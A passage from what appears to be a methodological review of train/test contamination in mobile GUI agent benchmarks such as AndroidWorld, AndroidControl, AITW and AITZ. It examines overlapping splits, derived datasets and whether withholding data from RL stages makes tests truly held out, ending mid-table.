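Training overlapped with the test even more directly in *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, which used the same 80-task subset of AndroidWorld for RL and evaluation. Its RL stage ran for 15,000 episodes, or nearly 190 attempts per task if they were evenly spread, and a replay memory kept the 50 most recent successful steps for each task. The success rate rose from 22.1% after SFT to 51.3% after RL. This is good evidence that the method teaches the agent the tasks it trains on, which is what a comparison of RL algorithms needs, but it doesn't show how well the agent would handle tasks outside the training set.

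More recent projects build larger pools, as *MobileRL* did with its 2,000 AndroidWorld tasks. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian et al., 2026) describes a family of agents from Apple. The first SFT stage used only public static datasets, including AndroidControl, but every later stage drew on the AndroidWorld emulator. To build the phone data, the team first had a stronger agent attempt a small set of tasks written by people. A vision-language model proposed further tasks based on these attempts, and the team repeated the process until the tasks covered what the environment offers. This produced about 42,700 phone episodes for SFT. For RL, the team chose roughly 3,000 tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed.

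The team selected the 3,000 RL tasks for difficulty, which does not exclude tasks that closely resemble the 116 test templates. The RL tasks are not simply those templates with new seeds, but they run in the same emulator as the test. The 8-billion-parameter model's 67.0% on AndroidWorld is therefore best read as a score on a familiar environment.

Still, much of the improvement doesn't seem to require that familiarity. The base model scores 47.6%. When Gao and colleagues trained it only in synthetic phone and desktop environments, without the AndroidWorld emulator, it reached 60.3%. They also compared two kinds of RL for the model that had already gone through SFT, one in synthetic environments and one in the real AndroidWorld and OSWorld emulators:

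| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AndroidWorld | iOSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.8 | 12.8 |
| SFT, then RL in synthetic environments | 59.8 | 22.3 |
| SFT, then RL in the real emulators | 66.7 | 24.8 |

iOSWorld is a benchmark for iPhone agents, and none of this training used real iPhone data. RL in the real emulators beats synthetic RL by 6.9 points on AndroidWorld but by only 2.5 on iOSWorld. Some of the advantage is therefore probably specific to the AndroidWorld emulator. At the same time, the iOSWorld score nearly doubled after RL in the real emulators, so the agent must also have learned something more general than a set of Android tasks.

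### New instances, new templates, new apps

Gu and colleagues built the benchmark *AndroidWorld-Generalization* to measure how far RL transfers. They argue that earlier work either trained and tested on the same tasks or generated training tasks without checking for leakage. They divide AndroidWorld in three ways, which they call regimes, and trained a separate agent on each.

All three agents began as UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on a large collection of GUI episodes. Gu and colleagues trained each one with an RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent tried every task eight times, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and earned a reward of 1 if AndroidWorld's checking program found the task complete and 0 otherwise. They ran 500 training steps with the same settings in each regime, then repeated the experiment with another RL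 algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The gains below are in percentage points of task success on the test instances.

| Regime | Training: instances / templates / apps | Test: instances / templates / apps | Gain, GRPO | Gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen instance | 1,149 / 78 / 17 | 234 / 78 / 17 (same templates and apps) | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Unseen template | 836 / 57 / 14 | 54 / 18 / 14 (same apps) | 15.7 | 15.7 |
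| Unseen app | 905 / 62 / 12 | 48 / 16 / 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The gain shrinks as the test moves away from the training tasks, much as more AndroidControl data helped less on unseen apps than in domain. The team balanced the tasks' difficulty ratings across the splits, so the held-out tasks are not obviously harder. The amount of training data doesn't explain this pattern either, since the unseen-app agent trained on more instances and templates than the unseen-template agent. On both held-out templates and held-out apps, test success levelled off early while success on the training tasks kept rising.

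The paper's abstract gives 26.1% for unseen instances next to 15.7% and 8.3% for the other regimes, but the 26.1% comes from a different run, and the figure to compare with the other two is 21.8%. The agent behind the 26.1% figure trained for about 2,000 steps instead of 500, on a curriculum that began with easy tasks and added harder ones in stages. Gu and colleagues also tested it on all 116 templates, to allow comparison with other papers, and found that success rose from 23.0% to 49.1%. Its RL stage had used only 78 of those templates, so about a third of the test templates were new to it and the 26.1% isn't purely a result for unseen instances.

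Some "unseen" templates are also very close to the training tasks. One training template asks the agent to add a favourite location marker at given coordinates, and a held-out one asks it to add a location marker at given coordinates. In another pair, one template asks for the first event after a certain time on Sunday, and the other asks what is on the schedule at a certain time on Friday. Gu and colleagues rightly present such pairs as examples of transferable skills, like searching for a place or moving the calendar to the right date, but a held-out template with no similar template in training would be a stricter test. The team traced the skills behind five held-out templates that the agent failed before RL and completed afterwards, so a few such pairs could account for much of the gain.

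### What 48 instances can show

On the unseen-app test, each instance is worth 2.1 points, and the gain of 8.3 points amounts to four more successes out of 48. Suppose RL had no real effect, so that any instance whose outcome changed was equally likely to change for better or worse. Even if the agent gained four instances and lost none, the most favourable case, the probability of a change at least this lopsided in either direction would be

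$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

If it gained seven and lost three, the evidence would be even weaker. The evidence is stronger for unseen templates, with eight or nine more successes out of 54, and strongest for unseen instances, with 51 more out of 234. The data support a real gain on new instances of familiar templates. They can't show that new apps are harder for the agent than new templates, because those two gains differ by only a few tasks.

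This calculation also wrongly treats the instances as independent. The 48 instances are three versions each of 16 templates, and eight of those templates belong to one recipe app, Broccoli. The task manager Tasks has four, the map app OsmAnd two, and Clock and Audio Recorder one each. An agent that learns to find recipes in Broccoli can improve on several templates at once. D'Oro and colleagues warn that tasks in the same app share screens and navigation, and that error margins that ignore this are much too narrow. They recommend averaging within each app before averaging across apps. Here, that would make one Broccoli instance worth 0.8 points and one Clock instance 6.7, so with five apps either kind of average is fragile.

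PPO produced the same gains as GRPO on the two smaller tests, which is some evidence that the GRPO results weren't a fluke of one training run. But both runs started from the same model and were tested on the same few tasks, so the second run doesn't show whether a different selection of apps would give the same result.

A follow-up experiment measured more directly how much training on the test's own templates helps. Gu and colleagues took the agent trained for 500 steps on other apps and trained it for 50 more on new instances of the 16 test templates, with eight instances per app. Success rose by 10.4 points with a separate copy of the agent for each app, and by 6.3 points with one agent for all five apps. They propose this as a way to adapt an agent to a user's apps. The results are also a reason for caution when reading benchmark scores, because brief training on the test templates,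 with no repeated instance, added about as much as the entire earlier RL stage. These gains again amount to only five and three instances.

In all of these experiments, "unseen" refers only to the RL stage. The SFT data for UI-TARS is unpublished, so the model may have seen Clock, Broccoli or tasks much like AndroidWorld's before RL began. Such exposure could shrink the gain from RL by leaving less to learn, or enlarge it by giving RL a partly learned skill to strengthen. The 8.3 points are therefore an estimate of how much RL in some apps improves this model's performance in others, not of how well the model would perform in an app it had never seen at any stage.

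### The same tasks in other apps

The unseen-app regime changes the app and the task together, whereas *AnyAppBench*, the benchmark in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, changes only the app. It has 100 templates in ten categories, such as calendars, notes and text messages. Forty-eight templates keep the goal of an AndroidWorld task, and 52 are new, such as adding a world clock or forwarding a message thread. The researchers paired the templates with 11 original AndroidWorld apps and 41 new ones. A person had to be able to complete every task using the same basic actions as the agents.

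They tested 13 agents, which scored as follows on average:

| Source of the templates | Original AndroidWorld apps | New apps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 46.0 | 32.7 | −13.3 |
| Newly written | 45.2 | 31.4 | −13.8 |

The columns differ by app, and all 13 agents do worse on the new apps with both sets of templates. Part of the drop may be due to harder apps, since success varies widely between the new ones. Some agents may have trained on these apps, though, in which case the drop on a wholly unfamiliar app would be larger.

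The agents' main difficulty in the new apps seems to be finding the right controls in unfamiliar menus rather than working out what the task involves. The researchers gave five of the agents a short list of sub-goals for each task, written without reference to any app, so it didn't help them find controls. In five of the ten categories, the list raised success by 6.2 points on the original apps but by only 2.3 on the new ones, with wide margins of error on both. In the other five categories, success fell by 3.5 points overall.

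Comparing the rows shows whether agents benefit from AndroidWorld's templates having been public since 2024. If practice on AndroidWorld had taught agents the tasks themselves, they should score higher on its templates in both the original and the new apps. If it had taught them particular routes through particular apps, they should score clearly higher on its templates in the original apps, and those scores should drop more when the templates are moved to new apps. Neither pattern appears in the averages. Agents score only 0.8 points higher on AndroidWorld's templates in the original apps and 1.3 points higher in the new ones, so their scores on these templates drop slightly less after the move.

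This doesn't rule out an advantage, because the rows contain different tasks. If AndroidWorld's templates are harder, practice on them could raise scores just enough to hide the difference in difficulty. The results for individual models offer a hint of this. On the original apps, the five general-purpose and proprietary models average 4.0 points lower on AndroidWorld's templates than on the new ones, while the five models trained specifically for GUI control average 5.6 points higher.

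One agent, UI Voyager-4B, accounts for all of that 5.6-point lead; the other four GUI-trained models average 0.7 points less on AndroidWorld's templates. On the original apps, UI Voyager completes 53.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks but only 23.2% of the new ones. On new apps, its score drops by 25.3 points on the AndroidWorld tasks and 4.1 on the others. Extensive practice on AndroidWorld's tasks would produce this pattern, with high scores only where both the template and the app are familiar. The researchers note, however, that the training exposure of most GUI-trained models is unknown, and that a difference in difficulty that affects this agent more than others could produce a similar result.

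## How test material enters through derived datasets and conflicting splits

Developers can train on test items without using any file labeled "test", because researchers reuse public GUI datasets so often that the same recording may appear under several names, as training data in one release and test data in another. In some cases, a paper or dataset page documents the overlap. In others, the published descriptions don't rule it out, and one can only calculate how large it would be if nobody took steps to prevent it.

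### Datasets descended from AITW

*GUICourse* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports an overlap created by its own navigation dataset, GUIAct, and adjusts its test to avoid it. Most of GUIAct comes from websites, but its smartphone part was converted from AITW's General subset. The conversion removed screens without Android's bottom navigation bar, because GUIAct's format replaces "go back" and "go home" with taps on that bar. It also translated the other actions into the same format. The resulting smartphone data has 9,157 recorded tasks with about 67,000 training steps. General has 9,476 episodes, so if each recorded task is a separate episode, GUIAct contains 97% of them.

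Chen and colleagues then tested their agents on the version of AITW that Cheng and colleagues had re-split by instruction, leaving out the General subset. They fine-tuned both their agents and the original base models on AITW, so neither had an advantage from that stage. On the four remaining subsets, Qwen-VL trained on GUICourse data averaged 67.3%, compared with 65.8% for the original. Leaving out a subset also changes every agent's average. SeeClick's, for example, rises from 59.3% over five subsets to 60.6% over four.

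Anyone who trains on GUIAct faces the same overlap. *UIPro* (2025) describes an agent whose fine-tuning data include 64,300 steps from GUIAct's smartphone part. Its developers also used AITW, with the same training and test split as Cheng and colleagues, and included General in the test. That test has about 109 General episodes, one for each held-out instruction. If GUIAct's filters were unrelated to the choice of test episodes, GUIAct contains about 105 of those test episodes.

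This overlap is possible but has not been demonstrated. The developers used about 2,700 fewer steps than Chen and colleagues list, so they may have removed the test episodes, although their account of data cleaning mentions only other kinds of faults. Removing those episodes would not have fully restored the split by instruction, because General has about 17 recordings per instruction and the other recordings of each test instruction would have stayed in GUIAct.

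The scores are inconclusive. The larger *UIPro* model outscores SeeClick by 10.4 points on General and by an average of 11.8 on the other subsets, so General doesn't stand out. The smaller model outscores SeeClick by 13.0 points on General and 7.6 elsewhere, but that difference could come from the extra training on General's other tasks.

AITZ draws on all five AITW subsets. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided its episodes into 1,998 for training and 506 for testing, with all the single-step tasks in training. No instruction occurs twice in AITZ, so they could reasonably conclude that nothing leaks between the two sets. But they describe no attempt to align this new split with AITW's, so an AITZ test episode may be an AITW training episode.

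If two splits of the same *N* items are independent, the expected number of test items in split B that a model has already met in training under split A is

$$E = n_{\text{test}}^{B} \times \frac{n_{\text{train}}^{A}}{N}$$

The table applies this to AITW and AITZ. The first row assumes Zhang and Zhang's split by episode, which puts 80% of AITW in training. The second row counts instructions instead of episodes, because the two teams probably kept different recordings of most instructions. AITZ's training portion covers 775 of the 1,539 instructions in the three subsets shown.

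| Training data | Test data | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AITW, split by episode | AITZ: 506 episodes | about 405 episodes |
| AITZ | AITW, split by instruction (General, Install and GoogleApps): 308 instructions | about 155 instructions |

The second row matters for *UIPro*, which also trained on AITZ. *UIPro* made two training samples from each AITZ step, one with written reasoning and one without, for a total of 25,900. That corresponds to about 13,000 steps, slightly fewer than in AITZ's training portion and far fewer than the 18,643 in the whole dataset, so *UIPro* apparently used only the training portion. This would protect a test on AITZ, but *UIPro* tested on AITW, where roughly half of the test instructions in these three subsets could still have appeared in the AITZ data.

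Zhang and colleagues faced the first row's problem when they tested CogAgent on AITZ. CogAgent's developers had fine-tuned it on AITW without publishing the training data, so nobody else can determine how many of the 506 test episodes it had seen. Zhang and colleagues called their evaluation "zero-shot" because they did no further training on AITZ. Their main comparison is fairly safe, since they ran the same weights with and without added reasoning in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.3% with the added reasoning. Prior exposure is a bigger problem for comparing CogAgent with their other agent, Auto-UI, which they trained afresh on AITZ because AITW's training and test data were so alike.

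Researchers sometimes disagree about where a dataset came from. *UIPro* presents AMEX as an expansion of AITW's General subset, but Chai and colleagues, who created AMEX, describe a shared set of actions, not shared recordings. They found that adding AMEX to AITW training data raised accuracy on General by around 5 points. If AMEX contained General episodes, that gain would need the same scrutiny as a gain from GUIAct. But accuracy on Single rose about as much, so the result gives no particular reason to suspect shared episodes.

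### Collections that merge several benchmarks

Large training collections combine many of these datasets, and their descriptions do not always specify which portion of each they include, though readers can sometimes work it out from the sample counts. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) lists 74,722 AndroidControl samples before filtering, exactly the number of steps in the official training portion. After filtering and de-duplication, the collection has 80,221 training samples from AITW, AMEX, AITZ and AndroidControl. De-duplication removes repeats within a collection, but it wouldn't remove a test item that occurs only once. The researchers kept GUI-Odyssey out of the training set and used it as their out-of-distribution test, so the choice of split within GUI-Odyssey doesn't matter for that result.

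The training collection for *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is harder to trace. It supports two training stages, one for grounding (locating elements on the screen) and one for planning and reasoning. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the second stage at about 300,000 steps from 35,000 episodes. The first stage is partly assembled from other collections. The files in XLang NLP Lab's *aguvis-stage1* include material from SeeClick, GUIEnv (another part of GUICourse) and OmniAct, a benchmark for computer tasks. Neither the file names nor the totals show which splits the material came from. A developer would have to trace each file to its source before training an agent on the collection and testing it on one of those benchmarks.

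Benchmark material turns up in general-purpose collections. For *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) took training data from Wave-UI, a public collection of annotated screen elements. To avoid contaminating their own evaluations, they first removed entries that came from OmniAct, the web benchmark Mind2Web and the grounding benchmark ScreenSpot. They also specified that they used the training sets of Mind2Web, AMEX and AITZ, which are datasets of recorded tasks, to generate step descriptions. AndroidControl already has such descriptions, and in the same passage they did not specify which part of it they used.

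An overlap that is harmless in the paper that creates it can affect later evaluations. *AgentCPM-GUI* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists ScreenSpot among the sources for the first training stage of a phone agent. The paper reports grounding results on a new Chinese benchmark, so training on ScreenSpot does not compromise them. But the trained model was released, and anyone who builds on it and reports a ScreenSpot score would be testing on a benchmark that had already supplied training examples.

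Zhang, Lu and colleagues also combine AITW with AITZ in their supervised data, and AITZ is one of their tests. To reduce AITW's redundancy, they compared recordings of the same instruction and discarded those whose screenshots were too similar to one they had already kept, which left about 40% of the data. This procedure always keeps at least one recording of each instruction, so it cannot keep AITZ's test instructions out of training without a separate comparison against the AITZ test split.

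### AndroidControl screens in new packaging

AndroidControl's original release is about 47 GB, which encourages people to share smaller or more convenient versions. endlesswinds published the annotations for every split as text files and directs users to another collection, GUI-Actor-Data, for the screenshots. According to endlesswinds, GUI-Actor-Data includes images from all the splits but omits the test annotations. Training on GUI-Actor-Data's annotations therefore avoids the test questions, but anyone who generates new questions from all its images will train on test screens, perhaps without realizing it.

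Repackaging can also obscure the original split. The version by endlesswinds puts all four test sets in one file, and its training file has 13,594 episodes, compared with 13,604 in the original. Each record keeps its original episode number, so a developer can still look up which test set it belongs to. The developer can no longer do this if someone turns the records into new samples without keeping the numbers.

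*UIPro* generated 1.1 million new questions for its grounding stage from 23,400 AndroidControl screenshots, an average of 47 per screenshot. It does not report whether it excluded test episodes. AndroidControl has roughly 99,000 screenshots, of which 9,987 come from test episodes. *UIPro*'s selection would contain about 2,400 test screens if it was sampled without regard to the split, and none if it was sampled only from the training portion.

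The type of question affects how much a test screen in the training data could raise the score. About 577,000 of the questions ask the model to find an element from a user's intention, such as "focus on the Password textbox". The low-level AndroidControl test is almost the same task when it gives the model a step description and checks where it taps. With about 25 intention questions per screenshot, there is a good chance that at least one question about a test screen would concern the element the annotator tapped. Scores on the high-level test would rise less because it gives the model only the goal.

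The larger *UIPro* model, trained on a random subset of the grounding questions, scores 85.5% on AndroidControl with step descriptions and 64.0% without them. A gap like this is normal for that benchmark, so it isn't evidence that test screens were in the training data.

### Different papers, different splits

Two teams can each keep their training and test data apart and still produce an invalid comparison. Suppose a dataset has ten episodes of ten steps each, and the teams divide them as follows:

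| Team | Training episodes | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4, 9 |

Team B then downloads team A's model and runs it on episodes 4 and 9. The model has already trained on episode 4. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right on episodes it trained on and 60% on new ones. It scores 60% on team A's test but 75% on team B's. If team B's own model gets 65% of steps right on new episodes, it is the better agent but scores ten points lower than team A's model on team B's test.

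Half of the test was familiar in this example. If two independent random splits each put 80% of episodes in training, we would expect 80% of the test to be familiar and team A's model to score 84%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues report GUI-Odyssey scores of 76.8% for OS-Atlas and 75.0% for their own AgentCPM-GUI. They note that OS-Atlas used a different train/test split and is "not directly comparable". They also write that they ran all the baseline models themselves. If they ran OS-Atlas on their own test episodes, it may have trained on some of them. If the score comes from OS-Atlas's test set, the two test sets may differ in difficulty. The 1.8-point difference doesn't show which agent is better in either case.

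GUI-Odyssey's four official splits make such conflicts easy to create. *iSHIFT* (2025) gives the test sizes as 1,190 episodes for the task split and about 1,250 for the app split. If the splits are independent, the random split's training portion contains about 1,105 of the 1,381 tablet episodes in the device test. A model trained on that portion could then score well on a supposedly "unseen device" after training on episodes from that device.

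Combining the training files of all four splits would be worse, because the only episodes left out of training would be the roughly six, out of 8,334, that every split reserves for testing. *UItron* (2025) evaluates on all four test subsets, using the earlier version of the dataset. Testing on all four without overlap requires either a separate model for each split or a single model trained only on episodes that are in none of the test sets. The second option would leave about half of the dataset for training.

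AndroidControl has one official split, but researchers don't always use it in full. *UIPro* tests on a random sample of 500, while *UItron* follows the OS-Atlas team in reserving 1,000 episodes as an out-of-domain test. If those 1,000 come from the official test portion, they pose no problem for models trained on the official split. If they are a random sample of the whole dataset, about 890 would belong to the official training portion. UItron's own score would still be free of repeated episodes if its developers kept the same 1,000 out of training, but other models in the comparison might have trained on most of the test.

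### What the base model had already seen

Even when a team traces all its own data, its model also depends on whatever data the base model was trained on. Wu, Wu and colleagues built one version of OS-Atlas on InternVL-2, which they describe as trained without GUI data, and another on Qwen2-VL, which they describe as explicitly trained with it. Their description of Qwen2-VL confirms that it was trained on GUI data, but not that it saw any particular benchmark. Alibaba has since released the weights of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL without the full training data, so developers who build on these models cannot check that data for test episodes.

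UI-TARS has the same problem as Gu and colleagues' experiments on unseen apps. Yang and colleagues compared eleven earlier training methods for GUI agents, and UI-TARS is one of the three without open data. Even for the other eight, "open data" generally covers only the data each team added, not the base model's data.

Benchmark scores reveal little about whether a model has seen test material. *UIPro* reports 22.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B on AndroidControl's high-level test, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 62.9%. Differences in prompts and test samples may explain some of the gap. The rest could come from training on AndroidControl's training split, exposure to its test episodes, other GUI data or better general abilities. The same factors could explain UI-TARS-7B's 74.4% in the second evaluation.

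Developers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a base model with less prior exposure. The smaller *UIPro* model was built on a vision-language model that its developers call a "tabula rasa" (blank slate). They trained it first on general-purpose data to connect images with text, and then on interface data from listed sources. Most of its exposure to screens is therefore documented, although its language model may have read task descriptions during pre-training. It scores 46.0% on the high-level AndroidControl test, compared with 64.0% for the version built on Qwen2-VL. The Qwen2-VL version is also more than twice as large, so the gap doesn't measure how much Qwen2-VL's undisclosed training data helped.

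## Using a dataset in supervised training and withholding it from reinforcement learning

*MobileRL* correctly notes in the caption to its AndroidControl results that the RL stage included no data from AndroidControl. However, both supervised stages before RL had trained on AndroidControl, so it was not a held-out test, though readers could easily take the caption to mean that it was.

A model's training exposure is all the data that shaped it at any stage:

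$$E = D_{\text{base}} \cup D_{\text{SFT}} \cup D_{\text{RL}} \cup D_{\text{reward}} \cup D_{\text{selection}}$$

Here *D*<sub>reward</sub> is the data used to train any reward model, *D*<sub>selection</sub> is whatever the developers used to choose between checkpoints or training recipes, and *D*<sub>base</sub> is the base model's training data, which is usually unknown. A test is held out by app only if *E* contains no data from the test's apps, and held out by benchmark family only if *E* contains no data from the test's family. A dataset removed from *D*<sub>RL</sub> remains in *E* if *D*<sub>SFT</sub> still contains it.

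### The data behind MobileRL

One sentence in the main text of *MobileRL* seems to credit 97,900 SFT steps to human annotators and 23,600 to AndroidControl. The appendix shows that these are the totals for two successive SFT stages, and that each stage mixed both sources (the figures are rounded):

| SFT stage | AndroidControl, low-level | AndroidControl, high-level | Human annotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
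| Without written reasoning | 21,300 | 14,300 | 62,200 | 97,900 |
| With written reasoning | 7,200 | 4,100 | 12,200 | 23,600 |

AndroidControl supplied about 46,900 training samples (39% of the total), all from its official training split. The number of distinct screens is probably smaller, because one screen can have both a low-level and a high-level instruction, and the first and second stages drew on the same pool of demonstrations.

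The second SFT stage worked in much the same way as RL on stored steps. The team wanted the agent to write out its reasoning before acting, but the recordings contain only actions. So they had a model propose several pairs of reasoning and action for each recorded step, kept the pairs whose action matched the recording, and trained on those. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model. AndroidControl was absent from the stage the team calls RL, but the agent had already trained on AndroidControl's training steps, with the recorded actions used to check its answers.

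The RL stage itself used emulators. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on tasks from both AndroidWorld and AndroidLab, and the 9-billion-parameter agent trained on AndroidWorld tasks alone. The team tried both training sets for each model and reported the better option. If they chose by benchmark scores, the AndroidWorld and AndroidLab tests belong to *D*<sub>selection</sub>.

| Agent and test | Test's family in RL? | After SFT | After RL | Change |
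|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AndroidControl high-level | No | 72.8 | 71.3 | −1.5 |
| 7B, AndroidControl low-level | No | 91.9 | 91.4 | −0.5 |
| 7B, AndroidLab | Yes | 38.7 | 42.5 | +3.8 |
| 7B, AndroidWorld | Yes | 56.8 | 72.0 | +15.2 |
| 9B, AndroidControl high-level | No | 77.5 | 73.9 | −3.6 |
| 9B, AndroidControl low-level | No | 95.9 | 94.3 | −1.6 |
| 9B, AndroidLab | No | 45.0 | 53.6 | +8.6 |
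| 9B, AndroidWorld | Yes | 66.2 | 80.2 | +14.0 |

Both agents got better at finishing tasks but slightly worse at matching AndroidControl's annotators. The reward may explain part of this decline. A successful attempt earned the length of the shortest successful attempt divided by its own length, so a ten-step success earned 0.5 if the shortest took five steps. An agent that learns to take short routes will sometimes choose a different action from an annotator who took a longer one. But the reward can't explain all of the decline, because the low-level test largely fixes the route by describing the next step, and the 9B agent's error rate there still rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. That is a larger relative increase than on the high-level test, so the agent probably also got somewhat worse at carrying out single steps.

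### Why withholding from RL is not enough

RL starts from the SFT weights and adjusts them, so a model's final score can still depend on SFT. Leaving AndroidControl out of the RL stage would make it held out only if RL overwrote what the model had learned in SFT.

MobileRL's 7B agent evidently kept most of its gain on AndroidControl from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even though the dataset was withheld from reinforcement learning (RL). Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 62.9% on AndroidControl's high-level test. The agent scored 72.8% after SFT and 71.3% after RL. Taken at face value, 8.4 of the 9.9 points that SFT added remained after RL.

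These numbers are only a rough guide, partly because the two teams used different test code. A MobileRL agent predicts a box, and its tap counts as correct if the recorded point lies inside that box. More than 60% of the SFT samples also came from the team's own annotators, so AndroidControl doesn't account for all of the 9.9 points. Still, the results don't suggest that RL returned the model to its pre-SFT state.

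The drop in accuracy shows that RL moved the agent somewhat away from AndroidControl's conventions, but that doesn't make the test out-of-domain again, because a model that has partly forgotten a dataset still differs from one that never trained on it. The score alone can't show how much the agent has kept.

The drop also affects the team's reported records. Before RL, the 9B agent scored 77.5% on AndroidControl, above the best earlier result in the comparison, UI-Genie-72B's 77.0%. After RL it scored 73.9%, below both UI-Genie-72B and UI-TARS-72B (74.7%). The team writes that the RL version "largely maintains the score". That is fair for the 7B agent but generous for the 9B one, which got about 300 fewer of the 8,444 test steps right. The AndroidControl record and the 80.2% on AndroidWorld come from different checkpoints.

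### What the change across RL can show

A weaker claim survives. Let *A*(*S*, *R*) be the test score after SFT on data *S* and RL on data *R*. The change across the RL stage is

$$\Delta = A(S, R) - A(S, \varnothing)$$

Both checkpoints were trained on the same AndroidControl data. If *R* contains none, and the developers did not use AndroidControl scores to pick the RL checkpoint, then additional AndroidControl data cannot explain Δ. For MobileRL, the loss of 1.5 to 3.6 points on high-level instructions can therefore be attributed to practice in emulators.

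The 9B agent's AndroidLab result better shows the value of this kind of comparison. The agent's AndroidLab score rose by 8.6 points, or about 12 of the 138 tasks, and RL practice on AndroidLab can't have caused the gain because all the RL tasks came from AndroidWorld. The final 53.6% is still not a held-out score, since the SFT demonstrations followed AndroidLab's data-collection protocol and the team filtered part of the SFT data with a reward model built on AndroidLab tasks.

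What Δ leaves open is whether RL would have helped as much without the SFT exposure. If *S*′ is the SFT data with the test's family removed, that question concerns a different quantity:

$$\Delta' = A(S', R) - A(S', \varnothing)$$

The two can differ because RL may strengthen something the model learned in SFT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after SFT a model gives the right button on some AndroidControl screen a probability of 40% and a wrong button 45%. A test that takes the most probable action marks the step wrong. RL in AndroidWorld then teaches the model to read goals a little more carefully, the probabilities become 48% and 38%, and the step is marked correct. RL used no AndroidControl data, but without AndroidControl in SFT the right button might have started at 10%, and the same 8-point increase would have left the step wrong. Estimating Δ′ requires a second agent whose SFT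 data excludes the family.

RL depends on earlier training in this way partly because it can reinforce only what the model already produces. When the model attempts a task *G* times and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success to learn from is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

*MobileRL* used 16 attempts per task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% at *p* = 0.1% and 56% at *p* = 5%. SFT that raises *p* from 0.1% to 5% therefore lets RL usually learn from a task that it would otherwise almost never learn from. *MobileRL* reports that starting RL directly from a base model was too slow, and its 9B model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 7.7% to 66.2% before RL began. AndroidControl made up over a third of the SFT data, so it may have contributed to the AndroidWorld results as well.

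Zhang, Lu and colleagues found the same dependence with AgentCPM-GUI, which produced no reasoning during RL unless SFT had included examples of written reasoning. The English examples came from AITZ and AndroidControl, both of which they also use as tests.

Many RL methods directly penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the checkpoint where RL began. Yang and colleagues find that GUI agents benefit from a moderate penalty, although recent work in other areas often drops it. The penalty stabilises training and lets the SFT data continue to influence the model during RL.

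### AgentCPM-GUI's unnamed RL data

AgentCPM-GUI shows how much interpreting Δ depends on knowing what *R* contains. The table gives the scores Zhang, Lu and colleagues report before and after RL. "Type" is the share of steps with the right kind of action, and "exact" is the share that also have the right details, such as the tap position.

| Test | Type, before | Type, after | Exact, before | Exact, after | Change in exact |
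|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl low-level | 87.6 | 94.4 | 83.1 | 90.2 | +7.1 |
| AndroidControl high-level | 78.6 | 77.7 | 69.5 | 69.2 | −0.3 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 86.1 | 90.9 | 66.7 | 75.0 | +8.3 |
| AITZ | 79.0 | 85.7 | 61.1 | 76.4 | +15.3 |
| CAGUI (Chinese apps) | 96.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 | 91.3 | −0.2 |

The five tests come from four benchmark families, all of which were in the SFT data. Examples from AITZ were also used earlier, in the grounding stage. The paper describes the algorithm, reward and hardware setup for the RL stage but doesn't name the datasets. It refers only to "the collected trajectories", which could mean the team's own 55,000 Chinese recordings or the whole SFT collection.

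How to interpret the 15.3-point gain on AITZ therefore depends on what the RL data contained. If it included AITZ's training portion, the agent had more practice on the test's own dataset family, under nearly the same matching rule as the test. If it included AITW but not AITZ, the agent practiced on related recordings, some of which may have repeated AITZ test instructions. If it was entirely Chinese, the AITZ family was used in SFT but withheld from RL, and the gain would be impressive evidence that RL on one set of apps improves performance on another.

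On AndroidControl's low-level test, the agent chose the right type of action on only 87.6% of steps before RL, even though the test describes each step in words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without any training by this team, scored 94.1%. Since an ordinary base model doesn't have this weakness, it looks more like trouble with action formats than ignorance of AndroidControl, and RL on almost any recorded steps could have fixed it. Type accuracy rose by 6.8 points after RL, which accounts for nearly all of the gain on this test.

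Most of the improvement on AITZ is in the details of the actions. Among steps where the model chose the right type of action, the share that was fully correct rose from 77% to 89%. That share rose by about five points on GUI-Odyssey and by less than one on either AndroidControl test. Extra training on AITZ would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement in tapping if the SFT model was especially bad at tapping on AITZ's screens.

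Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that RL added little on AndroidControl's high-level test and CAGUI because those benchmarks have large, diverse training sets, so SFT had already covered similar cases. Size can't be the reason. The low-level test draws on the same AndroidControl recordings and gained 7.1 points, and GUI-Odyssey gained 8.3 although its training portion has more steps than AndroidControl's (roughly 95,000 under the random split, against 74,722). Diversity is a more plausible reason, since AndroidControl covers far more apps than GUI-Odyssey. CAGUI also had less room for improvement, because the agent already matched 91.5% of steps.

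Until someone identifies the RL data, these results show only that the agent reached 76.4% on AITZ after training on AITZ in at least two stages, and that its RL stage raised that score by 15.3 points.

### RL on the test's own family

Other teams do not withhold the family. *CRAFT-GUI* (Nong, Tang et al., 2025) applied RL to Qwen2.5-VL-32B using AndroidControl's training split, with no SFT stage of its own. Training began with tasks of at most three steps, moved on to tasks of four to eight, and ended with longer tasks and questions about screen content. The reward for a tap depended on whether the agent hit the same on-screen element as the annotator. The team then tested the same weights on the full AndroidControl test set and on AndroidWorld.

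| Test | Base model | After short tasks | After medium tasks | After long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl high-level | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
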